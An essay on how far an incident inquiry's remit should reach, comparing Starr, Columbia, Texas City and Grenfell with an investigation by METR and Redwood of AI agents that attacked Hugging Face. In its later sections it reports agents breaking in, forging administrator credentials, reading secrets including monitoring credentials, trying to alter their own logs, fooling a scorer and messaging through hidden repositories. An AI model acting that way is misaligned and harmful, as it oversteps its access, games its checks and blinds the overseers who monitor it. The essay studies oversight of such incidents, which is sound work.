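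A narrow remit also keeps investigators to what they are competent to judge. People who are good at reading agent transcripts may be poor at judging whether a board of directors supervised its executives properly. If they trace the causes up to the board, readers may trust their opinion of management because they trust their reading of the transcripts. The NTSB divides a crash investigation among specialist groups, which suggests filling gaps in skills by adding people. Leaving the board out takes fewer people and is reasonable for a first report of the kind METR described, as long as someone examines the board later.

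Limits on a remit can also slow an inquiry down, because its targets can dispute whether it has exceeded them. When Starr's office indicted Jim Guy Tucker, then governor of Arkansas, a trial judge dismissed the case as outside Starr's remit and an appeals court reinstated it. The dispute ended only when the Supreme Court declined to hear it in October 1996, sixteen months after the indictment. A similar dispute over a tax case had lasted nearly a year by the time Starr testified, and he thought an ordinary prosecutor would have faced neither. Transocean also disputed the Chemical Safety Board's remit. Concern about delay led Starr to oppose a fixed time limit, which he thought would encourage defence lawyers to stall until it expired.

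A narrow remit saves more time when it is clearly written. A remit to answer seven questions about a specified set of transcripts leaves little to argue over, whereas lawyers spent years arguing over what counted as "matters related to Whitewater".

### Audits that cover the same ground

A narrow remit makes it easier for customers, insurers and regulators to compare companies, because auditors are more likely to do the same checks if they don't follow interesting leads. Suppose one auditor reads 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts at company A and finds two in which an agent hid a mistake. Another auditor searches everything at company B, including training runs, and finds sixty such cases. Company B looks thirty times worse but may well be safer, because its auditor searched more material.

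Of the five arguments, this is the only clearly good one for a fixed list of checks, but it has two weaknesses. Companies can train their models to pass checks they know in advance, which is what Cotra worried about. Auditors may also file figures that are comparable but false, as many did in Gujarat.

A common core of checks, with time left over for the auditor's own questions, would keep most of the benefit of a narrow remit. Without that common core, reports are hard to compare. In Illinois, each company writes its own framework, so two clean reports may have little in common beyond the statute. New York City's single bias ratio is much easier to compare between employers, but it measures very little.

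### Secrets that an investigation could leak

A wider investigation carries more risk, even if all the investigators are honest, because every extra assessor adds an account and a laptop that a thief could attack. Someone who copies an advanced model's weights can run the model anywhere without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot get the copy back. Training methods are worth a great deal to competitors, and customers' conversations contain private matters that those customers never agreed to show an auditor.

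The usual reply, which Heidy Khlaaf made about the Hugging Face inquiry, is that nuclear and aviation inspectors already handle dangerous or valuable material. American law on cockpit recordings shows one way to handle such material. Under the U.S. Code, a court may let a party to a lawsuit obtain a recording only if the published material isn't enough for a fair trial and the recording is necessary for one. The court must then limit the recording's use to that case and forbid sharing it with anyone who doesn't need it. If the recording becomes evidence, the court must seal it.

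This answer works for documents, logs and conversations, but is less complete for weights. A nuclear inspector could hardly walk out with the fuel, but weights can be copied. A leaked cockpit recording hurts grieving families, but leaked weights could arm someone. The sensible course is for investigators to examine the model on the company's machines and under supervision, which is how METR and Redwood read OpenAI's logs.

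A security argument also justifies excluding a question only if answering that question would create a security risk. Testing why a model attacked a stranger may require access to the model, and tracing the behaviour to its training may expose valuable methods. But finding out who received the alert on 27 June, and what that person was told to do, requires some messages and an interview. OpenAI's agreement left out both of these questions, among others, and protecting the weights can't have been the reason.

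### Who writes the list

HSSIB has about as narrow a purpose as an investigator can have, but it is protective of its freedom to choose subjects. In the same session in which she defended the safe space, Benneyworth told MPs that it would be "concerning if someone told us not to investigate something". The two positions are consistent because witnesses need to know what an investigator will do with their answers, but they don't need to know in advance which hospital or decision it will ask about. Section 1154(b) similarly restricts what litigants can do with an NTSB report without limiting what the board can ask.

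Where a fixed list helps, the company under examination is a poor choice to write it. Comparing companies requires the same list for all of them, so no company can write its own. A quick first inquiry needs a short list, which METR, a regulator or the company that suffered the attack could draw up as fast as the developer. The legitimacy argument requires someone to authorise the subject of the investigation, and in Starr's case judges and an Attorney General did so, with no say for Clinton.

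The 1999 rules replaced the loose "related matters" with a specific statement of the facts under investigation, but they still left the Attorney General to draft it. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that this might bring back the problem the old law was meant to solve, because the Attorney General, a member of the president's cabinet, might be setting the limits of an inquiry into the president. OpenAI was closer to the subject than any Attorney General, because it chose the dates and agreed the questions for an inquiry into its own agents.

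## When is a wider inquiry justified, and who should authorise it?

Investigators working from a fixed list of questions may find evidence that the list left out the most important one. Inquiries were widened after two American disasters, the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 and the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005. In both cases the public learned things that a study of the physical failure alone would probably have missed.

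### Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003 while returning from orbit, killing its crew of seven. During the launch, insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, appointed a board to investigate under a retired admiral, Harold Gehman, so the agency under investigation had written the terms of the inquiry.

Members of Congress objected, and on 6 February Representative Bart Gordon and 16 colleagues asked President Bush to follow the model of President Reagan's inquiry into the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986. Five days later O'Keefe amended the board's charter to remove "any reference of NASA oversight or review", drop the schedule for finishing and provide for public release, according to *NASA adjusts independent panel after Congressional criticism* (2003). The board also gained final authority over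 the NASA staff who helped it, and could use people from outside the agency (Fox News' *Rules Governing Columbia Investigative Board Changed to Reflect Independence From NASA*).

Gordon called this a step in the right direction but still inadequate (SpaceRef, *Gordon Says Columbia Commission Changes Short of Goal*). At a joint hearing, the chair of the House Science Committee told O'Keefe that the charter's wording still didn't guarantee the board's independence. NASA then removed any requirement, "real or perceived", for Gehman to coordinate with the agency or wait for its approval, according to a NASA release that SpaceNews carried. By 18 February the board also had more freedom to hire outside experts (SpaceRef, *Space Shuttle Accident Investigation Board Charter Amended*, 2003).

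Most of these amendments concerned independence, but the inquiry's scope also widened. VOA reported in February that the board was replacing its NASA staff and wanted to examine NASA's management and safety practices as possible contributing causes. In April, Gehman told reporters that finding the root cause was only part of the charter and that lawmakers expected broad changes in how NASA was organised (Harwood, 2003, *Board to revamp NASA management organization*).

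Newspapers credited Congress with the wider scope, but The Space Review partly disagrees. It says Gehman rewrote the charter several times himself, and that anyone who heard him in meetings knew he didn't need pressure from Congress. Many of the board's members knew little about NASA beyond their own specialty, so in May one of its working groups briefed them on the shuttle programme's policy and budget history.

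In its final report in August 2003, the board concluded that NASA's organisational culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam. Foam had hit shuttles on earlier flights, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers wanted pictures of the damaged wing, but managers did not get them. An inquiry into the physical cause alone would have recommended a safer tank, which NASA needed, but the same managers would have judged the next warning about another part in the same way. When Gehman appeared before the House Committee on Science, the discussion covered NASA's culture, schedule pressure and the failure to act on earlier foam loss.

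### Texas City

The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 killed 15 workers and injured about 170. While the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) was still investigating, it found lapses in safety management that it considered an "imminent hazard". In August it issued the first urgent recommendation in its eight-year history, according to Claims Journal's *U.S. CSB Issues Urgent Safety Recommendation to BP Global Board* (2005). The board asked BP to commission and pay for an expert panel, including employee representatives, to review how the company oversaw safety at its refineries.

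BP agreed. James Baker, a former secretary of state, chaired the 11-member panel. One member had run the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme and had testified to Congress about safety culture after the Columbia shuttle disaster. The Baker Panel examined all five of BP's US refineries. It was not asked to find the root causes of the explosion, according to the CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*. The CSB continued that investigation itself while the panel worked.

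The two inquiries worked well together because each could examine something the other couldn't easily examine. The CSB could investigate the explosion at one refinery and use subpoenas if BP stopped cooperating. The panel had no such powers, and the CSB accepted that the panel's work could not proceed without BP's cooperation, but BP could give it access to all five sites. The panel also didn't have to decide why 15 people had died, which probably made BP's staff and lawyers more willing to help.

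In January 2007 the panel reported "material deficiencies" in safety at the five refineries. Its ten recommendations included a system for auditing safety and an independent monitor who would report to BP's directors for five years. The CSB's final report traced the explosion to failings at every level of the company, and asked BP to appoint a director with expertise in process safety (the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases). The CSB had started with a single explosion and the panel with a whole business, but both made recommendations about BP's board.

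The panel found no evidence that BP had intentionally cut costs at the expense of safety, while the CSB blamed "drastic cost-cutting" at Texas City (CNNMoney's *Safety panel slams BP over refinery blast* (2007)). Both could be right, since a company can cut a maintenance budget without intending to make anyone less safe. But someone who read only the panel's report might conclude that cost-cutting had nothing to do with the explosion, even though the panel was not asked to investigate its cause. BP could have quoted the panel's finding much as HireVue quoted its auditor, but the CSB's report made that harder.

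The panel was not fully independent, because BP chose to set it up and paid for it. According to the Baker panel, its charter also let BP comment on the draft, but only for factual accuracy, which is a narrower right than OpenAI had over the METR and Redwood report. Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the CSB, called the panel's work thorough, independent and credible in her *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board*, but she had proposed the panel. Better evidence of its value comes from the Department of Energy (2007), which circulated the findings to its own facilities as relevant to their safety. An inquiry limited to a single refinery explosion would have been less useful to them.

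### Three ways to change the scope

Columbia's investigators got a wider scope through letters, hearings and repeated redrafting. Other systems have a procedure for it.

Under section 5 of the UK's Inquiries Act, *Setting-up date and terms of reference* (2005), only the minister can change an inquiry's terms of reference, and the panel has no powers outside them. A chair who finds an important document outside the terms therefore can't compel anyone to explain it until the minister agrees to widen them. According to the official notes to the *Inquiries Act 2005*, the minister need consult only the chair, and the panel may make recommendations even if the terms don't require any. The chair therefore has more freedom over what to propose than over what to examine.

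The minister must tell Parliament what the amended terms are, but the Act doesn't require reasons. Some inquiries give them anyway. When the Lampard Inquiry published its final terms in April 2024, its chair also published a statement explaining how and why they had changed since the inquiry became statutory.

The arrangement is weakest when the minister's own department is under examination. In the infected blood scandal, the government moved responsibility for the inquiry from the health department to the Cabinet Office after victims objected. That was an improvement, but the government was still setting the terms of an inquiry into itself.

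Under the American rule for special counsels, the prosecutors who replaced independent counsels in 1999, the Attorney General first states the facts the counsel is to investigate. The counsel may also prosecute crimes meant to obstruct the investigation, such as perjury and destroying evidence (Federal Register, 1999). This extension is automatic, and it needs to be, because a suspect could otherwise defeat the inquiry by lying.

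Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), the counsel has to consult the Attorney General about anything else, and the Attorney General decides whether to add the new matter or give it to someone else. The counsel also consults the Attorney General about which part of the government should handle a matter that calls for a civil penalty or administrative action. FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 28. Judicial Administration § 28.600.4 Jurisdiction* reprints this provision. The Attorney General's choice over new matters is useful because someone else can follow up a new lead without enlarging one prosecutor's job, whereas Kenneth Starr's office took on four extra subjects.

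The public may not hear about an extension at the time, because the special counsel rule doesn't require an announcement when the remit grows. The Attorney General must notify senior members of Congress when a special counsel starts, leaves or finishes, can delay some of those notices for confidentiality, and may publish them if that would be in the public interest (CustomsMobile reprints the text). In August 2017 the official standing in for the Attorney General gave Robert Mueller, who was investigating Russian interference in the 2016 election, a memo listing the allegations he could pursue. The public first saw it the following April, with most of the text blacked out. Prosecutors have a fair reason for secrecy, because a published list would name people they may never charge, but someone investigating an AI company's monitoring has much less need for it.

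A phased inquiry avoids the request because its terms are broad from the start and the investigators begin with only part of them. After the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in London in June 2017, the prime minister set the terms and the inquiry's chair, Sir Martin Moore-Bick, divided the work into two phases. Phase 1 covered the night of the fire, and its October 2019 report found that the cladding on the outside of the building was the main reason the fire had spread. In Phase 2, the inquiry examined how a block of flats had come to have such cladding, which led it to investigate manufacturers, builders, the local council and government departments.

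The Grenfell Tower Inquiry did not publish its Phase 2 report until September 2024, seven years after the fire. Some witnesses from the companies involved would not give evidence freely until the Attorney General promised that prosecutors would not use their own answers against them. Seven years was a long wait for residents of other buildings with similar cladding, though they had at least learned from Phase 1 what the danger was.

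A later phase may also never happen. The Leveson Inquiry into the British press reported on its first part in 2012 and postponed the second, on unlawful conduct inside newspaper companies and their dealings with the police, until criminal cases had finished. The government cancelled the second part in 2018, although Leveson wanted it to go ahead.

| | Section 5 of the Inquiries Act | Special counsel rule | Phased inquiry, as at Grenfell |
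|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The minister, after consulting the chair | The Attorney General, after the counsel consults | The chair, within the minister's terms |
| Ground for widening | The public interest requires it | The counsel needs it to finish the work, or has found something new | None needed, since the terms already cover later phases |
| What the public must be told | The amended terms, through Parliament | Nothing at the time | The terms at the start, and each phase's findings in a report |

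METR and Redwood's three visits to OpenAI resembled phases of an inquiry, but only the evidence grew from one visit to the next. The questions and dates did not change after OpenAI and the investigators set them on 29 July.

### What should justify a wider scope

These cases suggest six conditions for widening an inquiry:

1. Evidence found within the remit points outside it.
2. The same cause could produce something worse.
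3. Nobody else with access is going to look.
4. Someone other than the examined party decides.
5. Whoever decides publishes the change and the reasons for it.
6. Questions of liability go to another body.

The requirement for evidence distinguishes a lead from curiosity. Gehman's board had a lead, because any study of the foam strike would turn up the earlier strikes and raise the question of why NASA had kept flying. The CSB's lead was a run of serious incidents at Texas City over two years. But the requirement is easy to meet, since most evidence suggests some further line of inquiry. Starr cited Vernon Jordan, who had helped both Monica Lewinsky and a Whitewater witness find work, and the judges accepted that link.

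A stricter test is to ask what worse event might follow. After Columbia, NASA intended to fly the remaining shuttles under the same management. BP had four other refineries under the same corporate oversight as Texas City. In both cases a narrow inquiry might have left people in danger. It is much harder to name a disaster that the last extension of Starr's inquiry could have prevented, although perjury by a president is serious. I think danger to other people is a better reason to widen an inquiry than the suspect's importance.

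Before widening an inquiry, investigators should also check whether anyone else with access will do the extra work. The Baker Panel did not need to investigate the explosion because the CSB was already doing so, and the CSB could leave the other four refineries to the panel. In the deletion case from the first section, the firm that hired the reviewer has little wish to learn about its forty other customers with the same permission. If the reviewer doesn't look into them, probably nobody will until another customer loses its records.

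Columbia strictly fails the condition that someone other than the examined party should decide, because O'Keefe made the amendments. But he had little freedom to refuse, since Gordon was asking the president for a different kind of inquiry and Congress could call NASA back to a hearing at any time. BP commissioned its own panel, but the CSB had already described what the panel should review. So it may be enough for an outsider to define the subject, or to be able to start a rival inquiry, even if the examined party signs the document. In the deletion case, that outsider could be the insurer, which originally recommended a reviewer and might have to pay if forty more customers lose their backups.

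NASA made its changes in public, which helped members of Congress see what was still missing. The special counsel rule doesn't require changes to be public. The reasons for a change matter as well as the new terms, because they let readers judge whether investigators are following evidence or looking for something to justify their budget. Janet Reno had that second worry about independent counsels.

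Widening an inquiry does less harm if the inquiry can't determine liability. British inquiries can't rule on anyone's civil or criminal liability, and a US special counsel, though a prosecutor, can't seek civil penalties unless the Attorney General grants that authority. If a wider inquiry could also determine liability, every extension would give witnesses another reason to stay silent and companies another reason to go to court. The Grenfell inquiry suggests that witnesses still fear a separate police investigation, so there also have to be limits on how their answers can be used against them.

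An inquiry could meet the conditions on evidence, danger and access but have nobody suitable to approve extending it. It would then be better for the investigators to publish what they found and say what they could not follow up than to extend the inquiry on their own authority. Investigators with compulsory powers would otherwise be using those powers for a purpose nobody had approved. Investigators who work by invitation can't really extend an inquiry alone, because the company holds the logs.

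### Following the agents past 13 July

OpenAI limited METR and Redwood's investigation to events up to 13 July, when Hugging Face locked the agents out. Six days later, agents took over parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Should the investigators have been able to extend their inquiry to the later events?

The best argument for a wider inquiry comes from the investigators' own data. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, and the copy contained entries up to 19 July. METR ended all its graphs at 13 July, even where its data ran further, because anything later was out of scope. So the investigators held some evidence about the following days but had agreed not to report on it.

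The gap also weakens findings about the agreed period. By 19 July agents had administrator access to the cluster that ran the message board, so they could probably have deleted or edited old messages before OpenAI copied them. METR thinks it unlikely that they changed anything important, but it can't rule this out and had no transcripts from the takeover to check. It found no agent that had succeeded in altering its existing logs by 13 July, but some had been trying, and it can't rule out that they managed it once they had more access. If someone might have tampered with records from the agreed period after it ended, an auditor would want to know what they did.

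The two episodes are also directly linked. According to OpenAI, agents in the earlier activity left signing-key material and code for forging administrator credentials in a part of the system that anyone could read, and the agents that regained administrator access on 19 July found both. The later agents decrypted the key and made themselves a new administrator credential. Removing the agents that attacked Hugging Face would therefore not have removed the tools they had left behind.

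The consequences were arguably more worrying than those at Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets in its internal systems, including sensor credentials for its cybersecurity monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An agent with credentials like those might be able to interfere with the software meant to catch it, though OpenAI hasn't reported that any did. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages.

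OpenAI's best answer is that these were two incidents. Its report covers the attack on its own infrastructure in a separate chapter and states that this activity did not contribute to the Hugging Face compromise. The investigators had agreed to study one attack, and it is reasonable to define that event as ending on the day the attack stopped. But OpenAI's answer addresses only whether the infrastructure attack helped cause the one on Hugging Face, and the signing key shows that the Hugging Face attack influenced the one on infrastructure. By OpenAI's account, the activity against its infrastructure also began on 9 July, inside the agreed period, when an agent planted a false copy of a trusted software image in the package store. OpenAI found no evidence that anything had run it.

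OpenAI has a stronger argument for limiting the inquiry, which is that time was short. The investigators had only six days on site, and examining another week of activity, which involved a second model and a different kind of attack, could have left them with two shallow accounts. They might have missed that the agents were trying to fool the scorer, which is probably the most useful finding in their report. People at Hugging Face and elsewhere also needed an answer in August.

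A wider inquiry also raised concerns about skill and security. The three investigators were experts on how models behave, but investigating a takeover of cloud infrastructure requires knowledge of servers. OpenAI was rebuilding the compromised systems at the time, and a detailed public account of how agents had entered them could have helped an attacker. CrowdStrike had the right skills, but it was assisting OpenAI's lawyers, so it could not replace an independent investigator.

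These are good reasons to do the work later or to redact technical details, but not to leave it out. The investigators could have published their Hugging Face report in August and then returned for a second phase of a few weeks with someone who understood the infrastructure. Nobody else had taken up the question by then. California sued in November, and its lawsuit treats the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. The state may eventually obtain the records from 19 July, but its lawyers will be trying to win a case. The lawsuit does mean that a court can deal with liability, which the investigators never had to do.

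On balance, the investigators should have been able to follow the agents until 20 July, when OpenAI shut down the message board, but only to find out whether the same group carried on after 13 July, what later agents took from it, and whether any of them had altered the records. A review of OpenAI's whole security system would have been a separate inquiry by other people, like the Baker Panel's review of BP's other refineries. The evidence justified the smaller extension, which would have made the original findings more reliable.

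The investigation had no minister or Attorney General who could approve widening it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the company's own review, but it is a committee of OpenAI's board. One online commenter on the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, suggested that the law should require companies to submit to an investigation once an incident passes a set level of severity. Such a law would settle whether an inquiry takes place, but it would also have to name someone who could widen the inquiry.

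Until then, the contract could let the investigators extend the dates by a fixed number of days whenever evidence from the agreed period points to events outside it, and let the company object only by publishing its reasons. The fixed limit would protect the company from an endless investigation, and the public would at least learn from a published objection which question the company had refused. Companies may find this easier to accept than it sounds, since Anthropic has already agreed to let METR see transcripts from outside the period of its four incidents.
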